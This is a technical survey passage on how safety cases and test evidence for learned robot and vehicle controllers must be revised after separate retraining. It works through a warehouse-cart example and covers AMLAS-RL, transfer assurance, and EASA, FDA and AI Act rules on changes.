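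Checking a test's results while it is still running causes a similar problem. Yu (2026), in *You Don't Need To Stay in The Loop*, simulated comparisons between robot policies with equal success rates. When an evaluator repeatedly applied a standard statistical test and stopped at the first favourable result, it wrongly preferred the new policy 16.1% of the time, about three times the intended rate. Two methods designed for repeated checking kept this error rate below 1%. They were slower, needing an average of 700 to 920 episodes to reach a decision when the new policy was truly eight percentage points better. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) develops another such method. The evaluator fixes the error rate and the maximum number of trials in advance and may stop after any pair of trials.

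Choosing the best-scoring of many candidates also inflates the winner's score. Yu calculated that the best of 27 results, each from 100 episodes, would overstate the true success rate by 9.8 percentage points on average. In one training campaign, the winning policy scored 63% when selected but averaged 56.5% over 1,200 episodes. Developers who choose a policy this way should test it again on new episodes before recording its score in the safety case.

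### Searching for rare failures

Most episodes in ordinary testing end without a failure. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) gives the example of a four-legged robot that fails about 3.6 times in 10,000 episodes. Seeing one failure takes about 2,800 simulated episodes on average, and seeing 100 takes about 280,000.

Importance sampling reduces this cost by simulating dangerous scenarios more often than they occur, then correcting for the difference. If scenario $s$ has probability $p(s)$ in operation and $q(s)$ in the test, the estimated failure rate is

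$$
\hat{\mu} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{p(s_i)}{q(s_i)}\,F(s_i),
$$

where $F(s_i)$ is 1 if the system fails in the $i$-th simulated scenario and 0 if not.

Say a person steps out in front of the cart on one trip in 1,000, and the cart then hits them 10% of the time. The collision rate is 1 in 10,000 trips. If somebody steps out in half the simulated trips, 1,000 trips produce about 50 collisions. Each collision has a weight of $0.001/0.5 = 0.002$, so the estimate is $50 \times 0.002 / 1{,}000$, or 1 in 10,000. Random testing would take about half a million trips to produce as many collisions.

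*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) applied two search methods of this kind to a commercial self-driving truck system and found failures where ordinary random testing found none.

Retraining can make the old choice of scenarios unsuitable. Suppose task policy 2 handles people just as well but also hits a shelf on one ordinary trip in 1,000. Its true collision rate is 11 times as high. The test contains only 500 ordinary trips, so there is a 61% chance that none includes a shelf collision, in which case the estimate stays near 1 in 10,000. The developers have to search again for the new policy's weaknesses and keep enough ordinary trips in the test.

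Most methods generate test cases to defeat one particular policy. *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead selects cases that reveal common faults across many policies. Developers can reuse these cases, but they still have to run the new policy on them.

### Running both versions on the same scenarios

If developers run the old and new versions on the same scenarios, they can see which outcomes changed. Totals can hide these changes. For example, each version might fail 20 of 1,000 scenarios, even though the new one fails 15 that the old one passed. *One Verdict Is Not Enough* (2026) compared results item by item for learned models that predict how a scene will develop. After two revisions of the test software, the comparison found changes that overall accuracy had hidden, including 43 regressions that a check of each item's most common result had missed.

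A single changed outcome may still be due to chance. When Yu tested one policy twice from the same starting states, 22 of 100 episodes ended differently, although the overall success rate was the same. Developers therefore need to repeat a scenario before they treat a new failure as a regression. They also need to compare policies from the same starting states. In Yu's simulations, the methods for repeated checking lost their guarantee when each policy faced its own random conditions, and one or both methods then far too often rated one policy as better when the two were equal.

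Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, used paired tests to study a fixed safety monitor on a simulated car as the car's neural controller received more training. They first recorded the controller's actions as it drove without the monitor. Then they replayed each trip with the monitor logging its alerts but unable to brake until the last two seconds before a crash. If the monitor could have braked earlier, a false alarm might have slowed the car and kept it from reaching the hazard.

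Terrosi and colleagues measured the monitor's coverage, which is the share of the controller's crashes that it prevented. Further training could make the controller safer on its own but reduce this coverage, because the remaining hazards were of kinds that the monitor handled badly. Sometimes the controller became safer while the whole car became less safe, as in the worked example of the cart. They conclude that any change to the controller invalidates the old coverage estimate. Their controllers were at an early stage of training, so the experiment shows that the problem can occur but not how common it is in mature vehicles.

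Logging the monitor's alerts without acting on them resembles shadow running, in which developers feed live inputs to a new module but leave the old one in control. Shadow running suits filter 2, because developers can see which of task policy 1's proposals the filter would treat differently. It is much less informative for task policy 2, because the cart still goes where task policy 1 takes it and developers never see the situations the new policy would create.

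### When do old test results count?

One simple rule is to discard a module's test results whenever the module changes. Yu's system automatically marks a policy's score as stale after retraining until somebody measures it again, although retraining had not yet triggered the rule in any logged run. The rule is too narrow for the cart because it would keep the safety critic's old scores after the task policy changes. Like the version labels that Jaradat and colleagues proposed, the rule works only if each result lists every module that ran in the test.

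Discarding all evidence from the old version can also waste evidence that is still useful. *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini, 2022) shows how to calculate how much that evidence supports confidence in the new version. Its main assumption, called unconditional improvement, is that the new version is at least as safe as the old one with probability $\varphi$, however safe the old one was.

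Let $p_r$ be the highest acceptable failure rate and $\varepsilon$ a lower rate that both versions may achieve. If the old version has an unlimited record without failures and the new one has passed $n$ tests without a failure, the confidence that the new version meets $p_r$ is at least

$$
C = \frac{\varphi(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\varphi(1-\varepsilon)^n + (1-\varphi)(1-p_r)^n}.
$$

In the worst case behind this formula, the new version fails at rate $\varepsilon$ with probability $\varphi$ and otherwise at a rate just above $p_r$. Each test without a failure makes the higher rate less likely. Before any new tests, $C$ equals $\varphi$, so even a perfect history guarantees no more confidence than the developers have in the change.

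With $\varphi$ at 90%, $p_r$ at 1 in 1,000 and $\varepsilon$ at 1 in 10,000, about 830 failure-free tests raise the confidence to 95%. If $\varphi$ is 50%, it takes about 3,270. The earlier figure of 2,995 uses a different definition of confidence, so the comparison is rough, but a history clearly helps little when the change is as likely to do harm as good.

Adding an independent monitor is a good candidate for unconditional improvement, because the new system should fail only in situations where the old one also failed. Retraining a network gives no such assurance. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues note that a change made to improve performance needn't improve safety, which rules out task policy 2, with its new routes, as a candidate. Filter 2 is a better candidate, since the developers train it to be safer. The developers would still have to justify $\varphi$, perhaps from how often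 earlier retrainings of the filter made it worse.

The assumption's being unconditional matters because, if we assume only that the new version is probably no worse overall, a longer record for the old version can eventually reduce confidence in the new one. The better the old version turns out to be, the easier it is for the new version to be worse.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, used the weaker assumption for a vehicle that had driven in winter and would now drive in summer. In their example, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios replaced about 120 summer ones. The vehicle's software stayed the same, and the paper leaves software updates to future work, so the cart's developers can't apply this ratio to a retrained module.

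### Releasing in stages

Developers can also limit the harm from a bad release by updating a few carts first. If 2 of 40 carts receive task policy 2, a fault in it causes about a twentieth as many accidents per day as it would across the whole fleet. Those carts also provide evidence from real operation, though more slowly than the whole fleet would.

Bishop and colleagues calculate how quickly a fleet of carts may grow. They start from the developers' prior confidence that no fault in the system could ever cause an accident. If that confidence is 82%, a month without accidents supports 95% confidence in another month without one. At 92%, a month supports about five more. At 50%, it takes five months without accidents to support one more. These figures assume a fleet of constant size. Doubling the fleet halves the time covered, because the carts make twice as many trips per month.

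A prior confidence of 82% is a demanding requirement for a learned controller. Bishop and colleagues think substantial confidence that a system has no faults is plausible mainly for simple safety monitors in restricted environments, such as a mine or a factory. Their method can instead start from confidence that the failure rate is very low, but it then supports predictions only over shorter periods.

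The calculation also assumes a constant failure rate, which a new version may change. Unless the developers can show that retraining has not made the cart less safe, the accident-free record restarts at zero. If they release a new task policy every month, they never have more than a month of evidence for any version, however long the warehouse has gone without an accident.

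## What must be redone in the safety case of a retrained controller?

A safety case contains test results, requirements, training records, reasons for the choice of tests, and the argument that connects them. Some of this material remains valid after retraining, and developers can save work by identifying it. AMLAS, the York method that set the 10% limit on a pedestrian detector's boxes, sorts the material by stage of development, which helps developers see where a change takes effect.

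### Six stages of assurance

AMLAS runs alongside the development of a learned component. Each of its six stages uses documents from earlier stages, produces new ones, and ends with part of the safety argument. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) presents a complete safety case, built with AMLAS, for the learned part of a pedestrian emergency braking system, although the system ran only in a simulator and under a deliberately narrow range of conditions. AMLAS was designed for supervised learning, so Imrie and colleagues adapted it to reinforcement learning as AMLAS-RL.

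| Stage | What the developers produce | What differs for reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Safety requirements that the system places on the controller | Nothing |
| 2. Safety requirements | Requirements that the training engineers can work to | They overlap with the system's own requirements |
| 3. Data management | A training plan, an internal test plan and a verification plan | The plans take the place of fixed datasets |
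| 4. Model learning | The trained policy, a development log and internal test results | The log has to include the reward function |
| 5. Verification | Results from an independent team | The tests have to measure more than the reward |
| 6. Deployment | Integration tests and a log of erroneous behaviour | The log has to record sequences of states |

### Where the boundary of the module weakens

In supervised learning, the second stage turns a requirement on the vehicle into one on the network, such as the limit on the pedestrian detector's bounding boxes. An engineer can check that limit without a car, so the safety case can treat the network as a separate module.

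A controller's safety requirements can rarely be separated from those of the whole system. Whether an action is safe depends on the actions that follow it, so Imrie and colleagues advise engineers to analyse sequences of steps instead of single actions. But a requirement on a sequence of steps describes how the machine behaves, which the system's requirements already do.

Their simulated delivery vehicle is an extreme case. It receives 48 range readings, 16 each for the goal, the unsafe zones and an obstacle, and sets the speeds of its two wheels. Besides meeting the 60% success rate and the limit of 20 timesteps in unsafe zones, it must keep its probability of hitting the obstacle to at most 0.1. Its energy runs out after 250 timesteps.

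The controller drives the whole vehicle, so the training engineers received the vehicle's requirements unchanged. A controller that only steers would share fewer of them.

None of the three works as a contract for a module. The collision rate depends on the sensors, the wheels and the surroundings as well as the policy. A new sensor could push the vehicle over the limit even if the policy stayed the same, and engineers couldn't tell from the requirement which of the two to correct. Modular safety cases in avionics rely on obligations that each part's own engineers can check.

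The cart's safety filter shares control with the task policy, so the cart's developers can give the policy a narrower requirement, such as a limit on unsafe proposals. In the worked example, task policy 2 met that limit, but the cart still failed five times as often. The developers therefore have to choose between a narrow requirement, which lets them assess the policy separately but omits its interaction with the filter, and a requirement on the whole cart, which covers that interaction but requires testing the whole cart after every retraining.

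### Evidence that belongs to one policy

The verification team for the delivery vehicle used a method called model checking as well as ordinary tests. They reduced each moment of a mission to the stage of the journey, the remaining energy, and the distances to the obstacle and the unsafe zones. From 5,000 trials, they estimated the probabilities of moving between each pair of these reduced states. A program called PRISM then calculated that the vehicle would reach its goal 60.4% of the time, spend an average of 17.5 timesteps in unsafe zones, and hit the obstacle 5.8% of the time.

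These probabilities depend on both the policy and the vehicle's physics, so if the developers retrain the policy, every probability may change and the team needs 5,000 new trials. Watson and colleagues' table of perception errors for the taxiing aircraft avoids this problem because it keeps the perception network separate from the controller.

Some of the vehicle's results would be weak evidence even without retraining. The limit on time in unsafe zones applies to every mission, but the team reported averages, and many missions could have exceeded 20 even though the average was 17.5. The 60.8% success rate in random trials was less than one percentage point above the required minimum, and chance alone can move the result of 500 trials by about four points. A retrained policy of the same quality could easily fail the same test.

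### Which stages does a change affect?

Under AMLAS-RL, developers return to an earlier stage when a requirement fails during development. AMLAS-RL doesn't cover retraining after release, but developers can use the documents each stage relies on to work out at which stage a change enters.

| Change | Earliest stage to repeat | What the developers can usually keep |
|---|---|---|
| More training, or a new random seed | 4 | Requirements and all three plans |
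| A new reward function | 3 | Requirements |
| A new filter or perception network around the same policy | 1 | The policy's training record, and requirements that still fit |
| New routes or a new building | 1 | Requirements that still fit |

In all four cases, the developers also have to repeat stages 5 and 6. When only the policy's surroundings have changed, they can skip stage 4 because they aren't training anything.

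Changing the reward function, which belongs to stage 4, also affects stage 3. Imrie and colleagues point out that the reward influences which states the vehicle explores, and therefore the properties of the data that stage 3 is supposed to assure. They leave this overlap to future work. Their reward function also shows why developers need to re-examine the tests when they change the reward. The vehicle earns points for approaching the goal, loses 0.1 for a timestep in an unsafe zone, and loses 10 for a collision. A collision therefore carries the same penalty as 100 timesteps in unsafe zones, although the requirement allows only 20. The reward encourages the required behaviour without encoding the limits, so developers who adjust the penalties can't predict from the numbers alone which requirement the vehicle will meet less well.

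A new filter affects the first stage because it changes the system description used there. It also affects the third stage, where AMLAS requires an assessment of whether the training data are relevant, accurate, balanced and complete. In reinforcement learning a simulator usually generates these data, so it has to reproduce the real dynamics, cover the operating environment, and give the policy the inputs it will receive in use. If task policy 1 trained with filter 1 correcting its actions, filter 1 was part of the simulator. Once the cart runs filter 2, the claim that the training data were relevant needs a new justification, even though the task policy is unchanged.

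When developers have to update both the filter and the policy, *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency* (2026) proposes updating the filter first. A fixed rule calculates the filter's new parameters directly from the changed models of the system. The developers then fine-tune the policy with the new filter running, retrain it from scratch, or design a new one. This order suits a filter with parameters such as a braking distance. The cart's safety critic has no such rule for calculating its parameters, so its developers would have to train and verify it before they could start on the task policy.

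The verification plan also becomes less useful once the developers know its tests. In AMLAS-RL, the independent team keeps its plan from the developers so that they can't train for the test. When the delivery vehicle failed after starting close to the obstacle, Imrie and colleagues recommended going back to stage 3 to reconsider all three plans, which reveals the test to the developers. A team that verifies a new task policy every month would have to keep devising new tests, or the old ones would gradually become part of the training.

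Stage 6 is the hardest stage to skip after separate retraining, because it tests the controller inside the complete system. Imrie and colleagues give the example of a policy that learns to drive in reverse all the time. It might meet all three navigation requirements and still damage the goods, depending on how the vehicle carries them. Only a test of the whole delivery would reveal this. The developers need such a test after retraining any of the cart's three modules.

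### Reusing the parts that haven't changed

York researchers have also proposed a way to avoid repeating all six stages. In *Transfer Assurance for Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems*, Picardi, Hawkins and colleagues (2023) say that current practice would require a full assessment and a new safety case for every retrained model, because nobody can predict how even a small change in the data will affect the model. They want the work to be proportionate to the size of the change.

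Their inspiration is transfer learning, in which developers freeze most of a network's layers and retrain the rest on new data. Transfer assurance would similarly keep parts of the safety case and reassess the others. The process has three stages:

1. **Initial development.** The developers complete AMLAS, then go through the safety case for assumptions that could stop being true and build a monitor for each important one.
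2. **Change analysis.** A monitor raises an alarm, or a developer wants to change the model. Engineers judge how the change affects the safety case and decide how to update the model, the safety case or both.
3. **Redevelopment.** The developers retrain as little of the model as they can, repeat only the AMLAS activities that the change affects, and update the monitors.

One of their examples is an object classifier with an accuracy of 0.87 for a class of object that the vehicle encounters once in 10 hours. The safety case accepts the resulting risk. These figures imply one wrong classification in about 77 hours. If the vehicle starts encountering the object once every two hours, the classifier makes a mistake about every 15 hours, even though the network and its accuracy haven't changed. A monitor that counts encounters would raise an alarm. The cart's perception network needs this kind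 of monitor when the developers retrain the task policy, since a new route can change how often the cart meets people.

A monitor of this kind reacts only after the cart has started to drive differently. Before releasing task policy 2, the developers can go through the same list of assumptions and count the encounters in simulation. The list is probably the most useful part of the proposal for separate retraining.

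Instead of retraining, the engineers may be able to restrict where the system operates and narrow the scope of the safety case to match. If the new aisle causes the trouble, for example, the manager could keep the cart out of it while people are working there.

It is less clear what the developers can keep when they do retrain. Picardi and colleagues suggest that they may not need to reassess the old data or the frozen parts of the network. That is reasonable for the data, because retraining doesn't make the labels on old images less accurate. It is harder to justify for the frozen layers, because most of the evidence in a safety case concerns the output of the whole network, and the retrained layers affect that output for every image. The distance estimate can get worse even if the frozen layers recognise the edges of a shelf as well as before.

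To reuse old test results, developers need a limit on how much retraining can change the controller's output. The certified parameter regions of Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues provide such a limit for classifiers, but in large models they cover only the final layers, with the other layers frozen. These regions could be combined with the reuse of old test results, though nobody appears to have done so.

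Picardi and colleagues describe a concept with examples but report no experiment. They write that they have no strategy yet for assuring only part of an incrementally trained model, the step that would save work. They also lack guidance on whether to collect new data, relabel old data or restrict the system's use. They plan to study other models later, including reinforcement learning policies.

### Finding the affected claims automatically

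In transfer assurance, people read the safety case and judge the effect of a change. In 2022, two groups tried to automate part of this.

In *Facilitating Change Implementation for Continuous ML-Safety Assurance*, Cheng, Doan and colleagues (2022) worked on a factory vehicle with a camera-based emergency brake. They attach tags such as "braking time" or "false positive" to every piece of evidence and every assumption, and store them in a database. When something changes, an engineer searches for the relevant tags, and a program highlights the parts of the argument that may be affected. Where possible, they also write the evidence as a measurable quantity or a logical formula, which the program can recheck with new values.

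Their example starts from the claim that a false alarm affects performance but not safety. If the network sees an object that isn't there, the vehicle brakes for nothing, and another vehicle might hit it from behind. In slightly simplified notation, the supporting formula is

$$
\forall t:\ \big(d(t) \ge d_B \ \wedge\ FP(t)\ \wedge\ F(t)\big) \ \Rightarrow\ \forall t' \in [t,\, t+t_B]:\ d(t') > 0 .
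$$

Here $d(t)$ is the distance to the vehicle behind, $d_B$ is the longest braking distance of that vehicle, and $t_B$ is the longest time that the vehicle in front takes to stop. $FP(t)$ means that the network has raised a false alarm, and $F(t)$ means that the combined sensor data also indicate an object nearby. In words, if the vehicle behind stays at least its braking distance away, a false alarm can't cause a collision.

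Now suppose the vehicle is the cart, which brakes at 1 metre per second squared. Task policy 1 drove it at 1 metre per second and task policy 2 drives it at 1.5, so it takes 1.5 seconds to stop instead of 1. A search for "braking time" finds the formula, and the program can check it with the new value.

The main difficulty with retraining is that somebody has to enter that value first. A change of camera or corridor width comes with a specification, but retraining changes thousands of parameters, none of which appears in the safety case. Before the developers can search for anything, they have to measure how the new policy behaves, including its speeds, its distances to shelves and people, and the share of its proposals that the filter rejects. The program can then trace each measured difference. If the developers don't measure a quantity, the program will report that the claims about it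 still hold.

Cheng and colleagues distinguish three outcomes of the search. If all the evidence still holds, the engineers update the stored values and close the task, though the researchers suggest repeating some of the tests anyway because the argument may have gaps. If some of the evidence fails, the engineers may be able to restore it, for instance by collecting more data. If the change alters what the network does, for example from drawing boxes around objects to labelling every pixel, people have to write a new structure for the argument.

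The paper's research prototype displays the argument as a tree and marks invalid evidence in red. The paper doesn't report how many affected claims the prototype found or missed, or how much time it saved. The work was motivated by moves between factory floors, which differ in corridors, speeds and available computing power.

In *Automating Safety Argument Change Impact Analysis for Machine Learning Components*, Carlan, Gauerhof and colleagues (2022) concentrate on arguments that a network had enough suitable data. When the range of inputs that the network may receive changes, their method analyses how this affects the datasets and the performance requirements, and recommends what the safety engineers should do. They implemented it in FASTEN, a safety engineering tool, and demonstrated it on a pedestrian detector for an automated driving system.

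The method could trace the effect of task policy 2 through the perception network's argument if the developers recognise that a new task policy changes the network's inputs. *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines* (2025) notes that the method relies on existing links between the system and the safety case and targets one template for arguments about machine learning components. An argument about a controller trained by reinforcement learning would need its own template, because engineers have no dataset whose sufficiency they could argue for in advance.

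### How much to redo

Once developers know which claims a change affects, they have to decide how thoroughly to check them. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends an impact analysis for every change that matters to safety, including fine-tuning and sensor recalibration. A minor change may need only regression tests aimed at what it affects. A change to the machine's body, physical authority, exposure to hazards or core behaviour may need a new evaluation of the whole system.

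By this standard, task policy 2 is a major change, because the new aisle exposes the cart to new hazards. Retraining for the old routes might be a minor change, but the developers can't know that from the training settings. They have to run the new policy in simulation to learn whether its core behaviour has changed, and by then they have done much of the evaluation.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) offers a pattern for the argument. The safety case states which version it covers and makes a comparative claim that the new configuration is as safe as the previous one. Regression tests, incident trends and release records support the claim, each dated and linked to the earlier version. For separate retraining, it matters that the claim compares configurations of the system rather than versions of one module. But a series of these comparisons can hide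 a slow decline, as with the acceptance tests for robot skills. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of learned models that predict how an environment will develop, adds that one successful update "is not evidence of sustained assurance". The argument therefore also needs a fixed limit, such as the cart's agreed collision rate.

### What European aviation asks

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is writing rules for learned components in aviation, and the industry is preparing a standard to go with them. None of the three main documents was final as of the latest reports.

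| Document | Latest known status | Techniques covered |
|---|---|---|
| NPA 2025-07, EASA's first rule proposal | Published in November 2025; comments closed in March 2026; EASA had yet to respond in September | Supervised and unsupervised learning |
| Concept Paper, Proposed Issue 03 | Published in June 2026; comments closed on 12 August | Adds reinforcement learning and symbolic AI |
| ED-324/ARP6983, the industry standard | Still in development in June 2026, with publication planned for December | Machine learning |

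EASA's NPA 2025-07 responds to the EU's AI Act, which leaves the detailed requirements for aircraft to aviation law. EASA describes the proposal as a set of detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that it sets out a general framework, which a second proposal will connect to the regulations for each part of aviation. According to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA doesn't want to treat AI as a simple software update. The framework classifies a system by how much authority it has and how it affects safety.

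EASA's first regulatory proposal on AI may not cover a learned flight controller, for two reasons. It leaves reinforcement learning to a later extension, and it covers only systems that assist people or work in a team with them (Avionics and Testing Innovations, *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*). A controller that flies with little or no human intervention belongs to a higher level, advanced automation. EASA (2026) announced in June that Proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper covers both reinforcement learning and advanced automation. However, a concept paper is guidance that helps to prepare later rules, so applicants with such a controller still have no final rule to follow.

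EASA's earlier Issue 02 is the clearest guide to the difference between fixed and still-learning models. *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, which sets the terms for EASA's rulemaking, uses it as the basis for the work. Issue 02 covers only models that developers train offline and freeze before approval. The cart's modules would qualify, because none of them learns while the cart drives. But each retraining produces a different frozen model, and approval of the old one doesn't carry over by itself.

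The next step depends on existing rules for changing an approved aircraft. European airworthiness law divides design changes into minor ones, which have no appreciable effect on characteristics such as reliability and operation, and major ones. An approved design company can often approve a minor change itself, while a major change normally goes to EASA. Retraining a flight controller changes how the aircraft behaves, so a company would probably need strong evidence to classify it as minor. Because the classification depends on the effect on the aircraft, a new perception network that passes all its own tests could still be a major change if the aircraft flies differently with it.

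In a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) also asks for evidence that the "AI-based system" performs its function safely within its declared operating domain. That evidence includes configuration control, monitoring and a link to the aircraft's safety assessment. EASA says that such systems may be sensitive to changes, including model updates, and that a model's behaviour "cannot be separated from the data and learning process" behind it. Developers who retrain one module would therefore have to renew the evidence about its data and training, then show that the system still performs its function.

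EUROCAE's WG-114 and SAE's G-34 committees are writing the industry standard, numbered ED-324 and ARP6983, that will give companies a way to produce this evidence. *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025) expects EASA to recognise it as a means of compliance, which would let companies show that they meet the rules by following it. *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (2026) lists an open consultation on the draft in 2025, and *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) gives December 2026 as the target publication date.

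The standard arranges development as a W, made up of two Vs. Developers design and validate the model in the first V, then implement it on the aircraft's hardware and verify it there in the second. If they retrained the model with the same architecture, they would have to repeat the first V. They might be able to reuse some of the work from the second, such as the analysis of computing time, but they would still have to check that the hardware reproduces the new model correctly.

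Much of the second V will come from DO-178C, the existing standard for aircraft software. Under DO-178C, developers who change approved software analyse the change and verify the affected areas again. This works if they can say where the effects end, but after retraining, the affected area is the whole network. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* quotes earlier research for EASA, which found that the link between a learned model's requirements and its implementation is statistical. The paper also suggests that neural networks don't behave deterministically, which is misleading, since a frozen network normally gives the same output for the same input.

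DO-178C also states that authorities approve software only as part of the equipment on an aircraft, not as a stand-alone product. The title of the ED-324 draft refers to aeronautical products "implementing AI", which suggests that ED-324 will follow the same principle. A company may be able to reuse a module's development records on another aircraft, but the approval will probably belong to the aircraft or the equipment.

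### Changes agreed in advance

Medical device regulators have gone further in planning for retraining. Since the end of 2022, US law has allowed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a change plan along with a device. The manufacturer can then update the device as the plan describes without applying again. Under the FDA's guidance, the plan should include a description of the planned changes, a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks.

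The unit is again the whole device, even if the plan covers retraining only one model in it. Under the guidance, developers should also assess how each planned change affects the others and what their combined effect is, which matters for any system whose modules are retrained separately. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues cite the joint principles for these plans that the FDA, Health Canada and the UK regulator published in 2023. A certified parameter region would suit such a plan well, because developers could submit the region in advance and later show that the new weights lie inside it.

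If the cart were a medical device, its developers might plan to retrain the task policy for new routes in the same building. The protocol would have to include measuring the filter's miss rate while the new policy drives the cart. If they had a second plan for the filter, they would have to say what happens when both changes are due at once. Testing task policy 2 with filter 1, and filter 2 with task policy 1, would leave release 1, 2, 2, which combines both changes, untested.

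The AI Act has a similar rule. As adopted in 2024, it requires that a high-risk AI system be checked again against the Act's requirements (a new conformity assessment) after a substantial modification. A change to a system that continues to learn in use doesn't count as substantial if the provider determined it in advance and documented it for the first assessment. The definition of a substantial modification also excludes changes foreseen or planned in the first assessment, so a provider can plan for occasional retraining as well. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, notes that the Act was amended that year and will take full effect in 2028.

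Assessment under the AI Act covers the AI system, which may be smaller than the machine that contains it. If a supplier sold the cart's perception network as a separate high-risk system, the supplier could retrain it under a plan covered by the first assessment. That assessment would not show how task policy 1 and filter 1 respond to the new estimates. *Towards Safe World Models* calls for the safety case to include the division of responsibility between model developers, integrators and operators. The cart's safety case would then name who must test release 2, 1, 1 before the new perception network reaches the warehouse.
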